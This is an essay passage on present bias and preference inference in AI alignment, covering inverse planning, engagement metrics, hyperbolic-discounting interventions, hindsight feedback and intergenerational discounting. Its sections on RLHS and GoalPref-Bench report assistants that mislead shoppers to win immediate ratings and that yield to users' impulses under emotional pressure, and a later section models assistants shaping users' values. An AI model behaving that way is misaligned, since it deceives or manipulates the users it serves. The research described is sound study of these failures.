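Evans and colleagues started this line of work in AI by building the bias into the planner. Their agent walks around a grid looking for somewhere to eat. It chooses by the standard planner's rule, known as softmax, with expected utility (EU) as the value of each action. What they changed is the way the agent values an action a, taken in state s, that lies d steps in the future:

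EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

The first term is the utility of the action itself, with a hyperbolic discount for the delay. The second is the average value of whatever follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there.

Naive and sophisticated agents can have the same tastes and the same k, and differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent predicts it using a delay of d + 1, as if its later self would still discount outcomes by their distance from today. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to 0, which is the delay its later self will actually use when choosing.

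To learn from an observed walk, the algorithm evaluates a large set of possible agents, each defined by its utilities, beliefs about which places are open, discount rate k, noise level α and type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). For each agent, it multiplies the probability of the observed steps by the agent's prior probability to get a posterior probability. Because the algorithm infers all these properties together, evidence that someone is easily tempted can change its estimate of what they like.

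Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two walkers. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and she stops there for a doughnut. Neither a simple preference for doughnuts nor one for the café explains her walk. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to another branch of the shop that was nearer her starting point, and if she preferred the café, she would have kept walking.

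Some invented numbers, with k = 1, show how a naive agent could do this. A doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −9 one step later, and a meal at the café is worth 4 on arrival and another 4 one step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 8 and the doughnut 1. At the start, the shop on Alice's route is four steps away and worth 10/5 − 9/6 = 0.5 to her. The nearer branch is three steps away and worth 0.7. The café is six steps away and worth 4/7 + 4/8, or about 1.07, so she heads there. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 9/2 = 5.5, while the café, still two steps away, is worth only 4/3 + 4/4, or about 2.33.

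Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would give in to the doughnut, so she takes a longer route of eight steps to the café. At the start, going to the café this way is worth about 0.84 to her, more than going to either shop.

The algorithm therefore infers from Alice's walk that she likes the café more than doughnuts, but not overwhelmingly more. If each half of the café meal were worth 10 instead of 4, she would have walked past the doughnut shop. The algorithm also allows for the possibility that she moves more or less at random. Beth's detour has a rival explanation too. If a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing it was closed.

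Beth's detour is also the single café visit in the earlier case of two meals at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The algorithm favoured the café there, with a probability of 0.59, because two visits to the doughnut shop don't cancel the evidence from a detour taken to avoid it.

### Comparing the algorithm with people

Nobody can directly check what Alice really wants, so Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's inferences with those of human subjects. They assumed that people are good at inferring what others want in simple, familiar situations.

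In the first experiment, 120 people saw two walks that suggested a liking for the café, followed by either Alice's walk or Beth's. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

The second experiment left out the earlier walks, and subjects weren't told whether the agent knew which places were open. Subjects explained the walks in their own words, 31 for Alice's and 40 for Beth's. They now mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. For both walks, the three explanations that scored highest with subjects also scored highest in the model.

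In the third, 50 people saw the two visits for doughnuts and the one to the café, and 54 percent inferred a preference for the café. This is close to the algorithm's 0.59, but with a margin of 7 points either way, it is also compatible with an even split. The 54 percent is a share of people, whereas 0.59 is one algorithm's degree of belief, so their similarity shows little more than that both slightly favored the café. Still, about half the subjects inferred a preference for the café even though two of the three visits were for doughnuts. The results are decent evidence against the idea that people assume someone likes most what they choose most.

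Agreement with human judges shows that people naturally interpret the agent's behaviour as a lapse, but it doesn't show that they are right. The judges may share a habit of treating doughnuts as a temptation and vegetarian food as an ideal. Sugden makes a similar complaint about how Thaler and Sunstein treat cinnamon buns. Researchers could test this by swapping the labels, so that the agent takes a detour around a salad bar to reach the doughnuts, and seeing whether people still infer that it prefers the place it visits less. Evans and colleagues list finding alternatives to human judgements as a priority.

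Evans later told Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, that separating biases from values is difficult or even impossible in general. He gave the example of someone who promises to clean the house, then gets a last-minute invitation to a party and can't resist going. The choice could reflect a bias, or the person could value living for the moment. A system that only observes behaviour has no obvious way to tell which, and formal proofs establish how far this difficulty extends.

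### What engagement hides

Online platforms face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they infer what users want mostly from what users click on and how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has nearly emptied it, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. To separate this mistake from the profit motive, the paper assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy.

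Each user in their model has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. After each post or video there is a probability p that it hooks system 1, and the user then moves on to the next item automatically. If not, the forward-looking system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item there is also a probability q that system 2 still wants more. As long as it does, an item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing and still cost W, but the user can't leave until system 1 loses interest. For a user who visits, this gives:

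- Expected net benefit to system 2: (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- Expected number of items viewed: 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

A higher p lengthens the session and lowers the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. With W = 1, v = 1.6 and q = 0.8, the formulas give:

| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Net benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
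| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.75 | 0 | 0 (the user stops visiting) |

If a platform raised p step by step, engagement would climb steadily and look like success until the user left altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this resembles how some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

The platform could also have lengthened the average session from five items to six by improving its content, with p staying at 0 and q rising from 0.8 to about 0.83. The benefit would then rise from 3 to 3.6. The platform can't use session length alone to distinguish this improvement from the change that cut the benefit to 2. A well-meaning third party, such as someone who writes a browser plugin to re-rank posts by past activity, would have the same problem.

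Correcting for system 1 doesn't mean removing everything that appeals to it. Content that hooks people may also be better content, and in that case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. A platform can reasonably offer plenty of beneficial content and still include some that mainly appeals to system 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. Their finding that engagement is a misleading measure of what users want depends on this choice, because longer sessions would look better if system 1's enjoyment counted too. They have some outside support from experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier. In their model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so visits and departures reveal more about its preferences than the time a user spends scrolling.

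### An AI that decides when to step in

Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, study an AI that tries to change how a person discounts. Their example is an app that reminds a patient that physiotherapy will get them back to a favourite sport. At each step the AI either does nothing or lowers the person's hyperbolic k, which makes them more farsighted for that step. The people are simulated, and each moves through a small network of states towards either a goal, such as doing the exercises, or a distractor, such as the television. The goal is worth 1 and the distractor less, but the distractor may be closer.

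The AI has to predict whether the person would reach the goal unaided. Planning with hyperbolic discounting takes a lot of computation, so Moore and colleagues looked for an exponential discounter that the AI could safely use as a model of the real person. They propose a discount factor of γ = 1/(1+k).

When a distractor is on the next square and the goal is one square beyond it, the hyperbolic person and the stand-in both multiply the goal's value by 1/(1+k) relative to the distractor's. When the two rewards are further away or further apart, the stand-in discounts the goal more than the person does. The stand-in therefore gives in whenever the real person would, so the AI never misses someone who needs help.

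The AI sometimes interferes needlessly. Suppose k is 1, so γ is 0.5, and the goal is two squares beyond the distractor. The goal is then worth 1/3 to the person and 1/4 to the stand-in. If the distractor is worth 0.4, both would give in, and the AI is right to send a reminder. If it is worth 0.3, the person would continue to the goal, but the AI predicts a lapse and sends a reminder anyway.

The guarantee assumes that the result of every move is certain, that the person never acts at random, that the journey itself is no burden, and that the AI plans as though its interventions made people perfectly patient. The AI also has to know k, which Moore and colleagues suggest estimating with a questionnaire. The established way of choosing a stand-in, the mean hazard rate, sets γ to e^(−k), or about 0.37 in this example. This stand-in is even more impatient, so the AI also misses nobody but interferes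 more often.

Moore and colleagues then ran simulations that relaxed some of these assumptions. An AI that intervened at every step had a false-positive rate of 0.8. The mean-hazard-rate method had a rate of 0.075, and γ = 1/(1+k) had an even lower rate.

The surprising result came when the AI had to learn how its environment worked as it went along. The simulated people really did discount hyperbolically, yet the exponential stand-ins earned more reward than a hyperbolic model that had the right discount rate. The hyperbolic model predicted people's valuations more accurately, but it was sensitive to errors in what the AI had learned about the environment. When it was wrong, it more often assumed that someone would manage alone when they wouldn't. Given the true environment, it did as well as an AI that knew everything. The stand-ins' pessimism about people seems to have protected them from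 their own ignorance. (An exponential this steep would give the distant future almost no weight, but that hardly matters in a network of 8 to 20 states.)

None of this tests whether people need correcting. Moore and colleagues give the goal the highest reward from the start, so the AI never has to find out whether the patient would rather watch television. They also treat a missed intervention as worse than an unnecessary one. If a designer picked the wrong goal, the same pessimism would make the AI repeatedly intervene to stop people from doing what they wanted. The model also leaves out preference reversal, so the simulated people never reverse their plans.

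O'Donoghue and Rabin offer an argument for intervening lightly when a designer is unsure who needs help. They show that a small tax on potato chips can greatly benefit people with self-control problems while doing little harm to everyone else, if the government returns the proceeds. In the earlier example, where c + p was 5, a tax of 0.2 makes an unbiased buyer give up only purchases whose pleasure is worth between 5 and 5.2, which were barely worth making. A buyer with β at 0.8 gives up purchases whose pleasure is worth between 4 and 4.16, each of which did nearly 1 more in harm than in good. A reminder from an assistant is a similarly small nuisance. But the argument still depends on c, so someone has to decide how bad the chips are for this particular person.

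### The rational agent inside the biased one

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the project of correcting people's choices to find their underlying preferences. They think it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to recover them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in the inner agent.

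Their main example is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. To find out which Joe really prefers, they imagine giving him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. This improved Joe, SuperReasoner, knows exactly what cake does to his health and how much he would enjoy it. But he still has Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to whichever is at the front. If reasoning doesn't settle how much health a slice of cake is worth, he makes no error by going along with the feeling, and Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

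The same objection applies to β. Someone who puts tonight's rest ahead of next spring's fitness need not have misjudged the date or the benefits. Their choice looks mistaken only when compared with a model in which β is 1. Infante and colleagues make the same point about methods that correct how people weigh probabilities, since people can depart from the standard formula even when they know the odds. The researchers would accept such corrections as "regularisation", which means adjusting someone's choices to fit a model that a professional finds useful. A designer could set β to 1 for that reason, but could not then claim to have discovered what the user really wants.

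Infante and colleagues' criticism seems to apply especially to Kleinberg and colleagues, whose system 2 is effectively an inner rational agent. According to Infante and colleagues, the slow, reflective system in theories of this kind evolved later than the fast one and mainly supports it, which gives no reason to expect the slow system to have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own. Kleinberg and colleagues do say that they use the two labels only to be evocative, without relying on the psychology. That answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't explain why system 2's preferences should be treated as the whole person's. Infante and colleagues allow that a two-system model may suit some people, such as drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail.

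The philosopher Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replied that a correction can rest on ordinary facts about a person. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, that seems to be enough evidence that his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do, and we don't need to assume an inner agent.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that Joe's regrets depend on where he is. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. If he had reached the cafeteria hungry and without enough money for cake, he would have regretted not bringing more. Asking Joe which regret reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when he gives it.

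This is a good answer about Joe and one slice of cake. It is weaker for a smoker whose wish to quit is present before, after and often during each cigarette, because a change of setting then makes little difference. The long-run criterion works best for people like the smoker, whose preference at one moment conflicts with their preferences at nearly all other times. A defender then needs only to observe what the person wants at different times, without a theory of the inner self. The criterion gives much less basis for choosing between two moods when both are common, as they may be for Joe.

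Defenders can also define someone's corrected preferences, without relying on psychology, as those they would have if they were consistent. But a person can become consistent in more than one way. The gym member could start keeping the plan to exercise or stop making it, and consistency alone gives no reason to prefer either.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is best for a person from choices alone, the cautious approach that Thoma defends. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, such as the layout of a counter, which can affect behaviour but which the planner treats as irrelevant to what is best. When choices conflict, the planner can discard suspect ones, meaning those made when something impaired the person's ability to take in information or do what they intended.

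For the gym member, the case for correction then depends on whether the choice to stay at home on Tuesday evening is suspect. If the designer thinks tiredness stopped the person from doing what they intended, the system should ignore that choice and rely only on the plan to exercise. If tiredness was just a drawback of going that the person was entitled to consider, both choices count, and the system has no grounds for correcting either.

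## The case for letting people's own reflection decide

The gym member may be able to say whether tiredness on Tuesday was an obstacle or a good reason to stay at home. On the middle view, a system should find out, and should correct a person's impatience only where that person would endorse the correction on reflection. The decision then doesn't depend on the designer's opinion of exercise or on the person's mood on a single evening.

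Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the best-known account of preferences about preferences, describes three addicts who share the same craving and differ only in their attitude to it. One hates the craving and wants his desire to stay clean to win. Another is glad of it and would try to restore it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire wins. All three may take the drug equally often. On the middle view, a system should help the first resist and leave the second alone, but the third has no preference between his desires for it to follow.

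Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is only one more desire, so its authority over the rest is unclear. This objection seems less damaging for a designer than for a theory of free will. The designer needs some reason to side with one of a person's conflicting wishes, and respect for autonomy is a reason to choose the one the person already sides with, whether or not it is good for them.

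The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent system should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as far as people's wishes would then agree. The same standard can be applied to one person's impatience. Knowing more and thinking faster would correct mistakes about what exercise does. Becoming the person they wish they were would remove the temptation from someone who resents it, but would not change Proximus, who has no regrets.

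Nobody can observe an extrapolated wish, so the system has to predict it, and the more it idealises the person, the less that person can check the prediction. Yudkowsky recognised this problem and described extrapolations by their "distance". The distance is short if the person would readily agree with the extrapolation once someone explained it, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. Correcting present bias is usually a short-distance case, so it is one of the easier uses of extrapolation.

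Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to write the condition down. They treat a person's preferences as a state θ that changes as the person deals with an AI system. It has several layers, from passing wants through goals and commitments to values. Let τ be the whole course of events up to a time T, and θ_T the person's preferences at that time. A function D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back, and is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The system may act in a given way only if

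D(τ; θ_T) < ε

where ε is the amount of regret that the designers will tolerate. The system still tries to improve the person's well-being, but it can't do so in ways the person would later reject. Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch, without experiments. They leave open how to measure D, which parts of the past count as revisable and how to combine layers that disagree.

To use any of these ideas, a system needs evidence of what a person would endorse. It can ask them about their preferences, observe what they are willing to give up to restrict their future choices, or ask for their judgement in hindsight.

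### What people say about their own wishes

Asking people what they want is easy, and it can settle questions that their behaviour can't. A smoker who says they wish they didn't want cigarettes gives the system information that purchase records don't contain. But saying so takes little effort, and people know which answers sound respectable, so they will probably overstate their enthusiasm for exercise. Their answers may also depend on the setting, as Joe's regrets about cake do.

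Someone can sincerely wish they exercised more without wanting an assistant to refuse to cancel their workout. A careful system would therefore ask about the correction itself, such as whether it should cancel on request, remind the person why they booked, or refuse. It would also ask more than once, including on evenings when the person is tired, because an answer that stays the same when they are tired is much better evidence than a single answer given when they feel rested and motivated.

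### Paying to be bound

A person who agrees to a penalty for missing the gym gives better evidence of what they want than a person who only says they want to exercise, because they have something to lose. Economists have offered such commitments in field experiments, and most people turned them down.

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered customers of a bank in the Philippines an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they chose. Only 28 percent accepted, but after a year, savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, let smokers deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Eleven percent signed up, and smokers who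 received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who did not receive it.

The other 89 percent may have had reasons to decline besides being content to smoke. Naive people see no need for a commitment, because they expect to quit without one. Others want to be penalized for giving in to temptation but not for bad luck. In the gym contract with a penalty of 2, joining and exercising is worth 1 at the outset. If illness keeps the person at home, they lose the fee of 1 and a penalty that also counts as 1 after discounting, so the contract is worth −2. If the probability of illness is p, the contract is worth (1 − p) − 2p, or 1 − 3p. Anyone who expects to be unable to go more than a third of the time will therefore refuse, however much they want protection from their own laziness.

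Acceptance is also less informative than it looks. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that rewarded them only for keeping to a target. Many took contracts to go more often, and did so. But about half of these people also took contracts to go less often. Hardly anyone has to resist exercising too much, so many of them must have accepted for some other reason, such as confusion about the offer or a wish to please the experimenters. Taking a contract had little association with measures of present bias, and people wanted the contracts less after receiving information that made them more aware of their inconsistency.

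Commitments can also hurt the people who choose them. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John found that 55 percent of customers who took up a savings contract with penalties defaulted.

A system that uses commitment as evidence should therefore offer contracts in both directions and give less weight to the answers of people who accept both. It should treat a refusal as very weak evidence.

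### Judging after the consequences

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually collect a rating as soon as the conversation ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rating depends on a forecast of how things will turn out, and that the assistant can influence the forecast. They distinguish a conversation's foresight value, which is the utility the person expects given what they believe afterwards, from its hindsight value, which is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts. An assistant that exaggerates can raise the foresight value while lowering the hindsight value.

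Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), adds a step between the advice and the rating:

1. The assistant advises a user, who then makes a decision.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, for example whether the television the user bought has the resolution they needed.
3. An evaluator sees this outcome before comparing the assistant's service with an alternative.
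4. Developers train the assistant on these comparisons.

The simulation may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is.

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps of consequences and chooses between two courses of events by the logistic rule that developers use for ordinary comparisons. Let ΔR be the true difference in total discounted reward, and α the evaluator's reliability. The probability of choosing the first course then lies between σ(α(ΔR − e)) and σ(α(ΔR + e)), where

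e = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at a single step. As N grows, e shrinks towards zero, and the feedback approaches that of someone who saw every consequence. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, then e is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20 and below 0.05 when N is 50. If γ is 0.99, the same accuracy takes more than 750 steps, so feedback from patient people requires a much longer view.

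The theorem assumes exponential discounting, so its evaluator has no present bias to correct. It also works only because the evaluator's discount factor, γ, is below 1, which makes consequences beyond the horizon small enough to ignore.

Liang and colleagues used language models as simulated shoppers and evaluators. They scored a shopper's true utility at −1 if the purchased item lacked a feature the shopper needed, at 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and at up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item. An assistant that learned from immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' average true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating fell to 0.41 and true utility rose to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small model behind the assistant also simulated the consequences, so the method doesn't seem to need a very good simulator.

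They then tested assistants from both kinds of training on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. After questioning the assistant, participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item, with each return counted as regret.

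| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could barely tell the two assistants apart when the conversation ended, but the difference afterwards was large. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward an assistant for misleading people. It is much weaker evidence about impatience, because nobody in the study had to wait for anything and the shoppers' mistakes came from false information.

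If the student chooses a finished solution over a set of hints because they wrongly believe that reading it will prepare them for the exam, a simulated exam result corrects the mistake. If they know they will learn less but want the solution because it is midnight, the simulation gives them no new information. It might still change their choice by making a distant result vivid. Whether that change is better judgement or a response to pressure is part of the same dispute about present bias.

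In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to collect later judgements in real life. It asked people to rate a chatbot's response, then to rate it again when a related email arrived, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 pairs of ratings, with the two ratings in a pair about 44 hours apart on average. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that the chatbot described, then learned that the policy was no longer in force.

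The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five measures tested, and it was barely significant (p = 0.045). Most of the conversations were about homework. Still, the study shows that researchers can collect later judgements and that these can differ from first impressions. But 44 hours is too short for people to judge most of the choices where present bias matters, such as whether to save for retirement.

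### Keeping to a goal when the user objects

Knowing what a person endorses helps little if the assistant gives way whenever that person complains. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, built GoalPref-Bench to test for this. It contains 250 scenarios in which someone's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but also wanting extreme workouts. The assistant's instructions are to help with the goal, but they also explain why pleasing the user is tempting.

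In the long version of the test, one language model played the assistant and another copy of it played a user who spent ten rounds asking for shortcuts and resisting any advice that required effort. A third model judged whether each response favoured the preference over the goal. The odds of favouring the preference rose by about 40 percent with each round (a coefficient of 0.35 in a logistic model). When the simulated user drew on personal experiences, feelings and relationships, the odds were more than four times as high as with ordinary objections (a coefficient of 1.53). Giving the assistant only a profile of the user made no detectable difference.

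So an assistant may start out serving the goal a person endorses and end up serving the impulse, especially if the person makes emotional appeals. However, the result comes from one model and simulated users, and the scenarios stipulate which wish is the genuine goal. A real person who objects for ten rounds may be giving in to temptation, or may be finding out that they never wanted the goal very much. The benchmark counts it as a failure if the assistant yields in either case, while on the middle view it is a failure only if the person is giving in to temptation.

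AI companies address the conflict in their published guidance. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks its model Claude to consider users' immediate desires and also their well-being, including their long-term flourishing, though it notes that Claude's behaviour may not always match these ideals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's equivalent document as a framework that covers, among other things, respect for users' freedom. Summarising an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that its models should help users make "their own best decisions" by understanding their goals and giving critical feedback when appropriate, without steering them towards an agenda. OpenAI's wording is closer to the middle view because it leaves the decision with the user. Anthropic's reference to long-term flourishing, on its own, would also fit the long-run criterion, because an outsider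 could try to judge it.

### Which self reflects, and when

A person's verdict on a sacrifice can change several times, and Kanwal and Tran's condition uses only the verdict at time T. The gym example shows how much this matters. Once someone has decided to buy the membership, the fee no longer affects the choice between exercising and going home. Exercising takes an effort of 16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later. We assume that the person discounts the past as they do the future, by a factor of 1/(1+t). The second row shows a much harder workout with the same benefit.

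| Effort of exercising | Verdict when buying | Verdict at the gym | Verdict when the benefit arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −8 + 10 = 2 | −16 + 15 = −1 | 30 − 8 = 22 |
| 40 | −20 + 10 = −10 | −40 + 15 = −25 | 30 − 20 = 10 |

For the ordinary workout, a system that treats the person's last verdict as final will get them to exercise, while one that uses their verdict at the gym will let them go home. The harder workout takes more effort than it is worth even without discounting, and the person opposes it beforehand and at the time. Yet they approve of it afterwards, because the benefit is at hand and the effort has faded. So a judgement in hindsight can also be biased, in favour of sacrifices that an earlier self has already made.

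Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises a more general answer from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. If the three verdicts in the table count equally and are in comparable units, the ordinary workout totals 23 and the harder one −25. Both results agree with what the person would choose without discounting. This improves on asking only the last self, but somebody has to choose the weights, and a person who reflects on them does so as one of the selves being weighted.

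Real hindsight has further distortions. Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. People also judge the same decision more harshly after a bad result, so someone who skipped a medical check-up and then fell ill may condemn a choice that was reasonable when they made it. Simulating many possible outcomes, as RLHS does over the course of training, should reduce the influence of bad luck, whereas asking a real user a single follow-up question would not.

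People's regrets can even later reverse. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that people's regret at having indulged themselves faded with time, while their regret at having missed out on pleasure grew. A student may wish the week after a holiday that they had worked more, and years later that they had travelled. A system that relies on people's reflection therefore needs some other basis for choosing when to ask, because it will learn to correct impatience if it asks after a week, but may learn to encourage it if it asks after ten years.

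Like the long-run criterion, the middle view works best for people such as Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose verdict hardly depends on when he gives it. When someone's reflection is mixed, as Joe's may be about the cake, a system that follows this view should probably only offer a reminder.

### When the system shapes the answer

An assistant that talks to someone every day can change what they will later endorse. Under Kanwal and Tran's condition, a system can reduce regret either by serving the person better or by making them easier to please.

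Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modelled a less deliberate version of this problem. An assistant keeps an estimate M of the user's values V. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, while the assistant's influence moves V a fraction s of the way towards M. Because M reflects the values the user used to hold, the assistant pulls the user back towards them.

Suppose someone who never cared about exercise has an experience that changes their mind, so V rises from 0 to 1 while M is still 0. With λ = 0.1 and s = 0.5, V falls to 0.5 after one step and M rises to 0.1. If nothing else affects the person, both settle at about 0.17, and most of the change is lost. If the assistant then asks whether it is serving them well, they will say yes. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust trap" for a related situation, in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees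 with them, even though both no longer fit the world around them.

These equations describe simulated people, and the strength of the pull is an assumption. Tomašev and colleagues cite some evidence that a pull exists, from a randomised experiment in which people who wrote with help from an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy towards the model's. Even asking people to reflect can alter their reflection. One of the eight people in the browser study said that the repeated questions had made them more suspicious of the chatbot's flattery.

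An assistant may also have its own time preferences. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave language models choices between sooner and later rewards, and found that prompts could make some reasoning models choose the later ones. A company could use such a prompt to influence users while they work out what they want, and then cite the conclusions they reach as the users' own considered view.

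As a remedy, Kanwal and Tran propose capping the system's influence on a person's preferences, both at each step and in total. They measure this influence by comparing how the preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed under some baseline. The cap would rule out the worst manipulation, but the baseline is hard to choose. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that if the baseline is no intervention, the cap may also prevent the system from helping an addict whose preferences would otherwise get worse. Developers could also put the same questions to similar people who have not used the assistant. A large gap between the two groups would suggest that the assistant had influenced its users' answers, although it wouldn't show which group had reflected better.

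### People who will not be there to look back

People can judge a choice in hindsight only if they live to see its result. A smoker who dies at 60 can't report at 70 whether the cigarettes were worth it. When the result comes generations later, nobody who made the choice is alive to judge it. For example, residents who are draining their town's groundwater may look back in thirty years, with the wells still full, and be entirely satisfied. The people who later find the wells dry can't endorse or regret that choice as their own, because they didn't make it.

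Simulation only partly helps. A system could show current residents the dry wells before asking them to rate a plan, much as RLHS shows a shopper the wrong television. Some would probably discover that they care more about later residents than their water use suggests, and on the middle view the system should then act on that concern. But only current residents rate the plan, so if they look carefully at the dry wells and still prefer cheap water, the middle view gives no further reason to object to the pumping.

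A designer might go further and simulate the verdict of someone who will live in the town a century from now. That verdict would be a language model's guess, and no real person could correct it in time. Before counting it, the designer would have to decide that future residents have standing, and living people can't make that decision for them by reflecting.

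## The case for counting future people whatever the living prefer

An AI system might persuade Alice, who stopped for a doughnut on her way to the café, to eat better. She would both give up the doughnuts and enjoy the better health, so she could reasonably object that her diet was her own business. The same system might persuade her to use less water so that people living in her town in 2200 have enough. She would again make the sacrifice, but those people would get the benefit. She could still object that the sacrifice was too great, but not that her water use affected nobody else.

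The fourth view holds that people may be entitled to neglect their own future but not other people's, so a system should count future people in its objective even if everyone now alive would rather ignore them when fully informed and after long reflection.

Limiting Alice's water use to protect future people isn't paternalism, because it isn't done for her own good. Mill's principle allows interference to prevent harm to others, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, offers it as an example of how an AI system could follow people's wishes within objective limits. The case for the limit also doesn't depend on whether present bias should be corrected, so someone who agrees with Sugden that Alice's doughnuts are her own business can still support it.

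But Mill's principle applies less neatly to people in 2200 than to a neighbour. A town's water policy affects who moves there, who meets whom and when they have children. After two centuries, everyone who finds the wells dry may be someone who would never have existed under a different policy. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. On some accounts, the pumping hasn't harmed these people, because they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been. Few people conclude that dry wells don't matter, but a defender of the fourth view can argue better from how well off later residents will be, whoever they are, than from harm to particular people. Mill's principle gives that argument less support.

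### Ramsey and Pigou

In 1928 the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey published a theory of how much a society should save, which assumed that society does not discount later enjoyments. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou similarly blamed it on people's "telescopic faculty". In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek quote Pigou's view that the state should protect the future to some degree against both "our irrational discounting" and "our preference for ourselves over our descendants". Pigou listed these separately, and people can prefer themselves to their descendants without being mistaken about their own interests.

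Economists still use a formula that goes back to Ramsey's paper:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the yearly return that a riskless project must earn to justify cutting consumption now, g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and ρ is the rate of pure time preference. Many economists write ρ as δ, but it is a rate, whereas the δ in the β-δ form is a weight. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year and η is 1, then r is 2 percent even when ρ is zero. Someone who agrees with Ramsey can therefore discount later people's money, because they will be richer and need it less, without discounting their welfare.

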